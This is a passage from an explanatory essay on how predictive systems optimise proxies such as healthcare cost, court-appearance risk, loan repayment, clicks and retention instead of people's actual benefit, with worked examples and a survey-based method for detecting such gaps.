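The choice of label almost doubled the share of Black patients, while the models differed much less in how well they found expensive or ill patients. Saving money was one of the programme's aims, which gives some reason to predict cost. But such programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, while spending more on services such as primary care, so even a hospital that cared only about money would have had reason to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost.

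Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random at each score level would have given 18.3%, and enrolling those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

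The new labels have weaknesses too. A condition is recorded only if someone has diagnosed it, so a man who never reaches a doctor may still get a low score. None of the labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme, although illness is a better proxy for that than cost. Someone with six advanced conditions may gain less than someone with two who keeps running out of insulin, even though hospitals assume that the sickest patients gain the most.

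Soon after the study appeared, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and asked it to stop using the product unless the company could show that the software didn't discriminate. Since May 2025, a federal rule issued in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use variables such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. But checking the inputs for race would not have found the fault in Optum's software, because the software didn't use race and the bias came from the label. The rule doesn't make companies publish what their scores predict, so outsiders can't easily tell how many hospitals in 2026 still allocate care by predicted cost.

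### What a bail prediction leaves out

After an arrest, an American judge may have to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) asked whether an algorithm could make these decisions better. They used data on about 750,000 defendants in New York City, where the law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. Their model predicted that risk from the defendant's record and current charge.

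Nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have come back to court. To get around this, the researchers used the courts' almost random assignment of cases to judges, which meant that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. They started with the people lenient judges had released and had the algorithm pick the riskiest of them to jail until it matched the jailing rate of stricter judges. They could then compare the algorithm's choices with the stricter judges' choices, using only defendants whose behaviour they had observed. In a simulation, the algorithm reduced crime, including missed court dates, by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to about 42% fewer people without increasing crime.

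These gains may be illusory if judges care about something that the label omits. Economists call the resulting error omitted-payoff bias. Suppose a judge puts the harm of a missed court date at 10, the harm of jailing most people at 2, and the harm of jailing a parent of small children at 5. She releases a father of small children with a 30% risk of missing court, because 0.3 × 10 = 3 is less than 5. She jails a childless man with a 25% risk, because 2.5 is more than 2. Her choices look like a mistake if risk is all that counts, and an algorithm that ranks people by risk alone would jail the father and release the childless man, although the judge applied her values consistently.

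The researchers tested for the goals that judges seemed most likely to have and the algorithm left out. A judge may worry more about a violent crime than about a missed hearing, so the researchers checked whether the algorithm's choices would lead to more crime of other kinds. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime. A judge may also want to avoid jailing a disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic defendants, and the researchers found release rules that kept the gains while reducing racial disparities.

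Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions. Mechanically following its predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. It should have given worse results if judges depart from their usual practice for good reasons, such as something they notice in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges often respond to noise as if it were signal.

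This is strong evidence that judges predict missed court dates badly, but weaker evidence that the algorithm's decisions would be better overall, because the tests cover only recorded outcomes. The crime figures don't show, for example, whether a defendant lost his job during a month in jail. Jailing fewer people would avoid some of this harm, but jailing the same number might not if the algorithm chose more people with jobs and children.

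### When a loan harms the borrower

Lenders usually predict whether an applicant will repay, which matters to the borrower as well as the bank. But the two may need different odds for a loan to be worthwhile. In a simulation, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, assume that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150. If p is the chance of repayment, then

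expected change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The average change in points is zero when p, the borrower's chance of repaying, is two-thirds. A borrower with a 70% chance of repaying gains 7.5 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 15.

The bank's threshold depends on how much it loses from a default compared with what it earns from a repaid loan. If it loses 4 times as much, it breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. If it loses 10 times as much, it breaks even at about 91%. In both cases, a bank that cares only about profit refuses everyone whose score would probably fall, as well as some people whose score would probably rise, such as an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying.

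Banks that maximise profit may lend to very few people in a disadvantaged group. Two possible remedies are demographic parity, which requires a bank to lend to the same share of each group, and equal opportunity, which requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. The bank then maximises profit within the rule. Neither rule sets a fixed cut-off for loans, since the cut-off depends on who is in each group.

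In an invented town, the large group has 800 people, of whom 440 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and 360 have a 40% chance. The small group has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance, 20 a 75% chance and 60 a 20% chance. A bank earns 1 from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default. The bank lends to the same 440 people in the large group under every rule, but its loans to the small group depend on the rule.

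| Rule | Loans to the small group | Lowest chance of repayment among those borrowers | Bank's profit | Average change in the small group's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20 | 90% | 230 | +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 40 | 75% | 225 | +14.25 |
| Demographic parity | 55 | 20% | 180 | −1.5 |

Under equal opportunity, the bank lends to 20 more people it would otherwise have refused, and they gain from a loan on average. Under demographic parity, it lends to those 20 and to 15 more who will probably default, and the losses of those 15 outweigh everyone else's gains. The bank accepts these losses because if it lent to fewer people in the small group, it would have to give up profitable loans in the large one.

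Liu and colleagues applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank 4 times what it earned from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When a default cost 10 times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three rules lowered their average score. The researchers also prove that, under other conditions, equal opportunity can lower a group's average score, and can lead a bank to lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone.

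The figures of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and other values would move the borrower's threshold. The model also assumes that a refusal doesn't affect the applicant's score and that the bank correctly estimates people's chances of repaying. If the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, it lends them too little, and both rules are more likely to help.

A bank or regulator could instead target the outcome directly by choosing the loans that most improve the disadvantaged group's credit scores while limiting the profit the bank gives up. That requires knowing how loans affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that learns this from records of earlier decisions and their results, such as applicants' savings rates two years later. Savings may be closer to welfare than a credit score is, since a borrower who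 repays on time by skipping meals still gains 75 points.

### Whether people accept the decision

People can't easily judge whether a score was accurate, but they have opinions about whether it was fair. Psychologists have long asked whether people accept a decision because they like the outcome or because someone listened to them. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had an experimenter set work targets for students. Some students could give their views before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, too late to affect the targets, still thought it fairer than those who couldn't speak at all.

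The outcome of an automated decision seems to matter a great deal to how fair people think the algorithm is. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, described an algorithm to people online and told them what it had decided about them. People rated it as fairer when the decision went their way, and this effect was larger than that of telling them the algorithm was very biased against particular groups.

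Procedure also affects how people judge a decision, though some safeguards help much more than others. Martin and Waldman (2023), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, had people judge short descriptions of decisions by companies. Notices and impact assessments generally did not make the decisions seem more legitimate. A right to appeal did when the outcome was bad, but most of this benefit disappeared if the company had used an arbitrary factor such as the day of the week. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a loan decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the process seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

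People in these experiments on algorithms judged invented decisions, and someone who has actually been refused a loan may care more about the outcome and less about the explanation. The findings still suggest that felt satisfaction is a poor test of such systems. A bank could make refused applicants more content by adding an appeal that never changes anything, just as the students liked being heard after the target was final. Patients who don't know the extra-care programme exists can't resent being left out of it.

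Being heard may be good for people in itself, and an appeal that can change the result also corrects mistakes. For example, a very ill man with low medical costs could explain that he has no way to get to a clinic. If many appeals gave the same reason, the hospital would learn that its label was wrong.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Some researchers think that better labels and appeals are not enough. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticise the whole practice of using machine learning to predict a person's future and then deciding about the person on that basis. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight consequential systems to study in detail. They raise seven objections:

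- A prediction doesn't show which action would help.
- The label differs from the real goal.
- The people the system scores differ from those in its training data.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict.
- Accuracy differs between groups.
- People have little chance to contest a decision.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score, as in Goodhart's law.

The researchers found that these objections applied to all eight systems and that redesign could not easily remove them. They concluded that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

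The first objection is especially damaging because it applies even when a system predicts the right label perfectly. A court that knows a defendant will probably miss a hearing still doesn't know whether he needs jail or a reminder. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah found that text messages cut missed hearings for minor offences in New York by about a fifth. A system that only sorts people into "release" and "jail" can't detect this effect. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus similarly warn that an algorithm can cover up problems in a system that needs fundamental change.

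Defenders of these systems reply that people also rely on proxies, and often use them worse. Mullainathan, who co-wrote both the health study and the bail study, describes judges who treat similar defendants differently and who release high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. Judges also have to predict behavior from proxies, such as the charge or a defendant's manner. In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues reviewed 56 years of research on mental health professionals and found that statistical predictions were somewhat more accurate than clinicians' own. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues show in an economic model that algorithms can reduce discrimination compared with having humans make every decision. But this result depends on regulators seeing the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, which few companies disclose.

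The reply is convincing against anyone who would scrap an algorithm and return to unaided judgement, but less so as a defence of a particular system. Most comparisons of humans with algorithms score both on the recorded label, so they can't show who does better at whatever the label leaves out. Judges also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a score that hundreds of hospitals buy repeats the same mistake in all of them. But replacing a label is easier than changing the habits of thousands of doctors. The 84% reduction in the health study suggests that redesign can achieve more than Wang, Kapoor and colleagues allow, at least when the problem is a bad label.

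Their demand for evidence in advance still holds despite the reply, since it would be reasonable to ask the same of a new human procedure. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose questions about validity for staff to discuss when they decide whether to build a system. Some organisations could also run a trial. A hospital with too few places could allocate some at random and see whether patients with high scores benefit more. A court can't jail people at random, so it has to get its evidence from chance differences, such as which judge a defendant was assigned.

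## Predicting long-term outcomes from short-term signals

A hospital that allocated places at random would still have to wait a year or more to learn who had benefited. Online platforms can run randomised trials much more easily, but they also have to wait for long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. The companies care most about results over a quarter or a year, so they have to extrapolate from short-term results.

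Effects on retention can build up slowly, which makes them hard to detect early. On social media, a change to the ranking takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the gap to the full effect halves every month, a change that will eventually add 1% adds only 0.28% after two weeks. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 13 times as many users, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. Other effects shrink over time, as when Pinterest added notification badges to its app and daily active users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run.

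The longer an experiment runs, the more other factors affect its outcome. Over six months, the season changes, competitors release new products and the company alters many other features. Random assignment balances these influences between the groups, but they still add noise. Ranking models also keep learning from new data, so the system tested in June may differ from the one tested in January.

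### When early and late effects have opposite signs

Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which the short-term effect was the opposite of the long-term effect. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. In Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms, users were more active after one month but less active after two years. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms" made the biggest difference.

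The YouTube figures come from Goodrow, a YouTube executive quoted in John Doerr's 2018 book *Measure What Matters*. Facebook's early result comes from a 2019 internal document, and the later one from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Outsiders can therefore do little to check either analysis.

Participants in the 2026 workshop agreed that such reversals are rare, and that the public literature overstates them because they are interesting. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find an experiment in which a significant result had become significant in the other direction. Netflix's study of its own tests, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), also suggests that reversals are rare. According to Sigerson and colleagues, decisions made at two weeks would have matched those made at two months in 95% of the experiments.

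Two months is too short to catch some reversals, however. In one experiment, Facebook sent users only the most relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first and took a year to rise above the control group's. Companies also tend to stop experiments that start very badly or very well, so they have few long records of either kind. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Even if the Netflix figure held everywhere, two months of data would change about 500 decisions a year at a platform that runs 10,000 experiments annually.

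The known reversals mostly involve prices, the quality or relevance of content, or games that take more money from players until the players leave. In many of these cases, a company can gain in the short term by giving people something worse. If it launches whatever scores best after two weeks, it will tend to pick such changes more often than their overall rarity suggests.

### The surrogate index

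A surrogate is an early outcome that researchers use to predict the effect of a decision on a later one. Cancer researchers, for example, may use the size of a tumour as a surrogate for survival. The simplest surrogate is an early reading of the outcome itself, such as visits in the first week as a guide to visits over six months. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one prediction:

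1. Run an experiment and record the surrogates, such as clicks and viewing time, in the treatment and control groups.
2. Find records of other people that contain both the surrogates and the late outcome.
3. Use those records to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the surrogates and people's background characteristics. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
4. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment, and subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's.

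If the model is linear, the last two steps reduce to a sum:

predicted effect = γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + … + γₙΔₙ

Each Δ is the treatment's effect on one surrogate, and each γ is the weight of that surrogate in the model.

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogates. Formally, among people with the same surrogates and background, the late outcome must be independent of who received the treatment. A second assumption, comparability, is that the surrogates predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data. The third is that no hidden factor influences who receives the treatment, which random assignment ensures.

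Surrogacy can fail even when the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term signal. Suppose two users each click on ten posts a day, one because she loves the service and the other because a new design draws her in. The first is more likely to still be using the service next year, so knowing who got the new design helps to predict who will return, even among people with equal clicks. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden influences, such as the first user's love of the service, can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises but long-term retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for data with such influences.

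Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job programme from the 1980s, for which they had nine years of results. In Riverside, 4,405 welfare recipients were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Staff encouraged participants to take any job they could find. Over the nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict them from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, using a model trained on data from 13,725 people in three other parts of California.

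| Quarters of Riverside data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The effect was large at first and then faded. With six quarters of data, someone who assumed it would last would have overestimated the long-run effect by more than 80%, while the index came within 0.3 points. With one quarter of data, the index was much too low. The researchers also tested surrogacy directly and found that, with three quarters or fewer, the programme had a large effect that the surrogates didn't explain.

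Platform staff were less impressed by elaborate indices. They found that an early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on, and they distrusted models whose output changed for reasons nobody could explain. This is compatible with the Riverside result, because staff mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the late outcome, and in Riverside the early effect had the right sign throughout. Only its size was wrong, which matters when a change has costs, as a training programme does.

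*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide whom to target to increase revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Early revenue alone was a poor guide, as targeting rules that aimed at revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

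### When clicks rise and return visits fall

The method can get the sign of an effect wrong. In an invented example, a news feed's past records show that users who click on one more post a day visit on 0.5 more days a month. The company tests more sensational headlines, and clicks rise by two a day per user. The surrogate index predicts a gain of 0.5 × 2 = 1 day a month.

Clicks and visits rise together in the records partly because people with more free time do more of both. An extra click by itself brings someone back on only 0.2 more days. The new headlines also mislead users, who abandon both of the extra posts within seconds. For each post a day that they abandon, users lose trust in the service and visit on 0.5 fewer days a month.

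| Calculation | Change in days visited per month |
|---|---|
| Index based on clicks | 0.5 × 2 = +1.0 |
| Index based on clicks and abandoned posts | (0.4 × 2) − (0.5 × 2) = −0.2 |
| Actual effect | (0.2 × 2) − (0.5 × 2) = −0.6 |

Adding abandoned posts to the model corrects the sign, because the headlines do their damage through abandoned posts. The prediction is still too optimistic, since free time still inflates the weight on clicks. Athey and colleagues give a similar example, in which clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases but clicks on clickbait don't. They recommend adding the time people spend on the seller's website.

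Collecting more data of the same kind would not remove the bias caused by free time. Researchers used a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, to check estimates from ordinary records against the true long-term effects. Sigerson and colleagues report that the estimates were often biased, and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with rich statistical controls. The workshop therefore preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, though few companies have run enough long-term ones.

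### Choosing a proxy metric

A company that has run many experiments can look for early metrics that have agreed with long-term results. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025), by Google staff and a Harvard statistician, takes this approach.

They scored each candidate metric on two properties. Sensitivity is the share of past experiments in which the metric showed a statistically significant change. Agreement is the correlation, across experiments, between the metric's early change and the late change in daily active users, the company's main goal. Among 70 metrics, the more sensitive ones tended to have lower agreement. The early reading of daily active users had the highest agreement but the lowest sensitivity.

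The method combines metrics into a weighted sum that serves as a proxy for the goal. It searches for weights that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other weights would improve either the proxy's sensitivity to changes or its correlation with the goal without worsening the other. Suppose proxy A detects a change in 20% of experiments and has a correlation of 0.5 with the goal, while B manages 25% and 0.6. B is better on both, so there is no reason to choose A. If C manages 5% and 0.8, the company has to decide between B and C by how much correlation it will give up for faster answers.

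Zito and colleagues built a proxy from more than 300 experiments and tested it on more than 500 later ones. The proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the early reading of daily active users. Among experiments with a significant late result, the proxy was also significant in 72%, and the early reading in about 40%. The proxy was never significant in the wrong direction in these experiments, and was in less than 1% of experiments in other analyses.

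But "late" here meant the last week of a 30-day experiment. Facebook users with fewer quality terms were still more active after a month, so that change could have looked like an improvement even on a proxy that passed this test.

Chance can also exaggerate the agreement between early and late effects. If unusually keen users happen to land in the treatment group, both the early metric and the late outcome will be high, even if the treatment does nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

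A proxy may stop predicting the long-term outcome once teams optimize for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A participant in the 2026 workshop gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, which would break the link. Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months and recommend checking it against a long-term holdout.

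### Learning before the outcome arrives

Some systems have to choose continually and can't stop for an experiment. They can use a bandit algorithm, which tries options, observes the results and gradually favours the better ones, while still trying those it is unsure about. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) developed one for recommending new podcasts on Spotify, with the goal of increasing listening over the 60 days after a recommendation.

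Suppose 100 people try each of two new shows. For show A, 30 people listen again on day two, but only 5 are still listening in week three. For show B, the numbers are 20 and 15. A system that learns from day-two listening will keep recommending A. If it waits for the full 60-day results instead, it will learn nothing about either show until then.

Spotify's method uses each day's listening as it comes in. A statistical model learns from older shows how each day's listening relates to the 60-day total. For a new show, the model starts with a wide range of plausible totals and narrows it daily. The algorithm draws one value at random from each show's range and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with little listening data has a wide range, so the algorithm sometimes recommends it and collects more data on it.

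*Impatient Bandits* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a simulation with 200 podcasts. Learning from day-two results did about as well as the new method for a month and then fell behind, while waiting for full results did badly. Zhang and colleagues report that the approach also brought a significant benefit in a randomised test on the live service, and that Spotify now uses it in production.

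This is good evidence that a company can pursue a two-month goal without waiting two months each time. But the goal is still engagement, so if someone spends those 60 days on a show that makes him anxious, the algorithm will recommend it to more people.

### Inferring utility from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to get closer to what users value. They build on the model with two selves by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which data from within a visit can't separate impulse from utility. Their idea is that the timing of return visits can. A visit that only gratified an impulse should pull the user back briefly, while a useful one should have a longer effect. The rate at which a user returns is

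rate = μ + sum over past visits of (aβ₁e^(−β₁s) + bβ₂e^(−β₂s))

where μ is a base rate and s is the time since each visit. The strength of the impulse is a, and b is the strength of the utility. The impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

Suppose a visit has a = b = 0.25, with β₁ = 4, β₂ = 1 and time measured in days. Immediately after the visit, impulse adds 1.0 to the daily visit rate and utility adds 0.25. A day later, impulse adds 0.02 and utility adds 0.09. Each directly triggers 0.25 extra visits on average, so we can distinguish them by the timing of visits but not by the total number.

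Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a user's impulsive tastes and the tastes that reflect utility can both be identified from enough data on visits and their content. A system could then rank content by utility alone. This worked well in simulations, and ranking by engagement gave users much less utility when the two sets of tastes conflicted. But the simulated users were built to behave as the model assumes, and the method could not separate impulse from utility when both faded at the same speed.

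The method also needs a lot of data. One simulation used about a million visits by a single user, which would take 280 years at ten visits a day. A company would have to pool data from similar users, as the paper suggests. The proof also assumes that what users see does not depend on when they visited before, which may not be true of real feeds.

The model's most serious gap is that it leaves out addiction. If a compulsion brings someone back for months, the method will count its slowly fading pull as utility. The model also gives a reason for caution about using daily active users as a goal, because a company can raise that number by strengthening either the impulse or the utility.

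### From retention to welfare

Retention is more likely than clicks to track welfare. People usually decide to open an app before they see any post that could tempt them, and those who get nothing from it can stay away. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users put more effort into refining their queries, so the worse version could have looked more engaging by query count. But users gradually came back less often.

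A user's return to a service shows only that they prefer it to staying away. In the model with two selves, users keep coming back whether a visit is worth 5 or 1 to them, so a company could remove four-fifths of the benefit without losing any users.

People can also return for reasons other than benefit. Some use comes from habit, as the screen-time experiment showed, and students may use an app because their friends are on it, even if they wish it didn't exist. Others have no alternative. If a school posts its notices on only one app, parents will open it however bad it is.

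Retention can be misleading when people leave a service because it solved their problem. Suppose people leave a dating app only when they find a partner, and each month 10% of users find one on app A and 5% on app B. People stay for an average of 10 months on A and 20 months on B, so B has better retention although it is half as good at finding them partners. A needs twice as many new users as B to keep the same number of active users. Its reputation might attract them, but a team that tests changes on existing users would never observe that benefit.

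A defender of retention can reply that these are special cases, because most people's need for news or entertainment never ends and a good service should keep them. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated, and they expect return visits to give better information than engagement even if their model is only roughly right. Return visits are plausibly more informative than clicks, but that doesn't show that a change which raises retention also makes people better off.

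Retention can support conclusions about welfare only if it is a surrogate for welfare, meaning that a change to the product affects people's lives only by changing whether they come back. This is false for most changes to a feed. A feed that makes readers angrier or keeps them up an hour later affects them at every visit, even if they visit just as often, so retention could at best be one of several surrogates.

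Better evidence would come from many randomised experiments that measured retention and asked users about their welfare months later. A company could then check whether the changes that raised retention also tended to raise welfare. A correlation between retention and welfare across users isn't enough, because lonely people may visit more often and people with good lives may have more energy for everything. The company would also need separate evidence for notifications, ranking and features that make it harder to leave, since a surrogate that works for one kind of change can fail for another.

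Pooling experiments would make it possible to detect small average effects on life satisfaction without making any single experiment enormous. With 10,000 survey answers in each of two groups, the standard error of a difference in life satisfaction is about 0.014 SD, which is too large to detect most plausible effects. Across 50 such experiments, the standard error of the average effect falls to 0.002 SD, which is small enough to detect an average effect of 0.01 SD. This would require a million answers in total, ten times as many as Facebook collected in its 2018 survey on well-being.

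The surveys would have to include people who had left. If a change drives away the users it makes most miserable, average satisfaction among those who remain can rise even though the change harmed people. It would also help to run some of the experiments with reminders switched off and an easy way to move to a rival service. If a change still brought people back under those conditions, habit and a lack of alternatives would be less likely to explain their return. The workshop's reassuring findings can't substitute for this evidence, because its participants judged surrogates against long-term business outcomes.

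## How to detect a gap in a running system

Few companies have dozens of past experiments that included welfare surveys, but an evaluator with far less data can still look for a gap between what a running system optimises and what is good for people. The table lists six steps in order. The early steps require few resources, and their results help the evaluator decide what to measure in the steps that require more.

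| Step | What it can show | What it misses | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the intended benefit | Whether the system has a goal it could fail to meet | Harms nobody thought of | Anyone |
| Test the proxy against an independent measure | Whether high scores go with real benefit | What happens once the system pushes the proxy up | Anyone with both sets of records |
| Survey a random sample of items | What people think of what they see | Harm they don't notice | The company, or outsiders with volunteers |
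| Compare randomised groups over months | What the system causes | Small effects, and effects on people outside the trial | Mostly the company |
| Examine subgroups | Large effects on a few people | Groups nobody thought to check | Whoever holds the trial data |
| Ask again later about regret | Harm that takes time to appear | Harm people never discover | Anyone who can contact the same people again |

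### Naming the benefit and testing the proxy

An evaluator first writes down what the system should do for people, specifically enough that the results could show it had failed. For the extra-care programme, "better health" is too vague a goal. "Fewer emergency admissions over the next year" can be tested, although a programme could achieve that and still leave its patients lonely. The evaluator should choose the outcome before seeing any results. A team that tracks 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant change at the 5% level even if the system does nothing (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64), and it could then present that outcome as the goal.

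The evaluator then compares the proxy with a measure that wasn't used to build the system, as the health-cost study did with patients' illnesses. For a feed, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) suggests checking whether a proposed measure of value predicts users' answers when they are asked what they value. Engagement figures can't validate the measure, because it is designed to differ from engagement and should sometimes diverge from it. The paper also recommends finding out why people act as they do. Some people favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. A few dozen interviews could reveal these motives, which records of favourites don't show, however many are collected.

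Posts that users have already seen are a misleading sample for this test. Suppose half of the posts available to a feed are engaging and half are good, and the two qualities are unrelated. The feed shows every post that is engaging, good, or both. Among the posts that users see, half of the engaging ones are good, but all of the unengaging ones are good, because the feed dropped any post that was neither. An evaluator who studied only the posts users saw would wrongly conclude that engaging posts tend to be worse. Cunningham and colleagues warn that ranking by both engagement and quality creates this problem. Having people rate a random sample of all the candidate posts avoids it, but usually only the company can supply that sample.

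A company that has tested many changes can also check whether the ones that raised engagement raised survey scores. Kleinberg and colleagues propose this check to learn whether a platform's content is more like junk food or salad. The company has some reason to trust engagement for similar changes if the two measures usually rise together, and should rely on it less if they move in opposite directions. A company may have enough survey data for this check even when it has too little to rank posts by.

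### Asking about a random sample of items

Platforms show surveys about individual items on a small random share of impressions. Facebook, for example, asks whether a post was worth the user's time. *USM* (2024) describes surveys in a video feed that ask users whether they liked the videos they had just watched. The platform uses the answers to monitor satisfaction over time and to compare groups in experiments.

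Unlike click data, a survey can include people who don't react to what they see. Suppose 100,000 people see a video, 2,000 press "like" and 100 press "not interested". About 95% of the reactions are positive, but nearly 98% of viewers didn't react at all. A survey of a random sample of viewers might show that only 40% thought the video was worth their time. Surveys are especially useful for services that people use without clicking. Many readers of news newsletters only skim the headlines, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025), so clicks are a poor measure of their satisfaction.

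To learn about people's experience, a survey should sample views rather than posts. An internal Facebook analysis found that users were less likely to call a post "good for the world" if it had very high reach. A survey that gave every post an equal chance of selection would mostly cover posts that hardly anyone saw, and would make the feed look better than it was.

Choosing people at random doesn't mean that a random group will answer. The weekly survey in the newsletter paper was short, rotating through topics over five weeks with one question on each, and still got very few responses. If 10% of people answer and 60% of those are satisfied, the true share of satisfied people could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on what the other 90% think. An evaluator can narrow this range by paying a small random group to answer, which should bring in people who normally ignore surveys, and comparing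 their answers with everyone else's.

Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe often got significantly different answers when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger others. A user may enjoy a post and still think it is bad for the world, so the evaluator has to choose the question that fits the intended benefit. A company can also choose a wording because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. That may be a sensible way to find misinformation, but the correlation is then not independent evidence that users object to it.

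Several participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. People readily call a post "worth your time", so the question barely separates posts they found mildly interesting from those they valued highly. YouTube addressed this with a scale of "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This spreads out the favourable answers but leaves only one option for everyone who disliked the video.

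The models that platforms train to predict survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and answers, which means the models explain about 4% of the variation in answers. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, such a model will correctly pick which of two random posts got the better answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

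Even a weak predictor of survey answers can be useful for ranking, because a slight advantage adds up over thousands of choices. Some of the error also comes from the answers themselves, since the same person may rate the same post differently on another day. Several platforms found that a model's accuracy varied between users and between topics, such as cats and politics, so they might need extra survey answers where it does badly.

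Predicted survey answers are a poor basis for evaluation. Suppose a model has learned that people usually like the posts they linger over, and a new ranking promotes posts about car crashes, which people linger over without enjoying. The model then predicts higher satisfaction even though people are less satisfied. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) therefore treats the predictions as another proxy that a company has to keep checking against real answers.

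### Comparing randomised groups

People may rate every post highly and still lose sleep because of the feed, so the evaluator also needs user-level surveys, which ask about the service or about life as a whole. To measure the system's effect, a company can ask these questions of users with the current system and of a randomly chosen holdout group without it, ideally after several months. The main obstacle is that this comparison requires many responses.

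Let d be the true effect in standard deviations and n the number of people who answer in each group. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). A result is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total:

d = 2.80 × √(2/n), so n = 15.7 / d²

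| True effect (SD) | Answers per group | Invitations per group if 10% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 3,900 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 15,700 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
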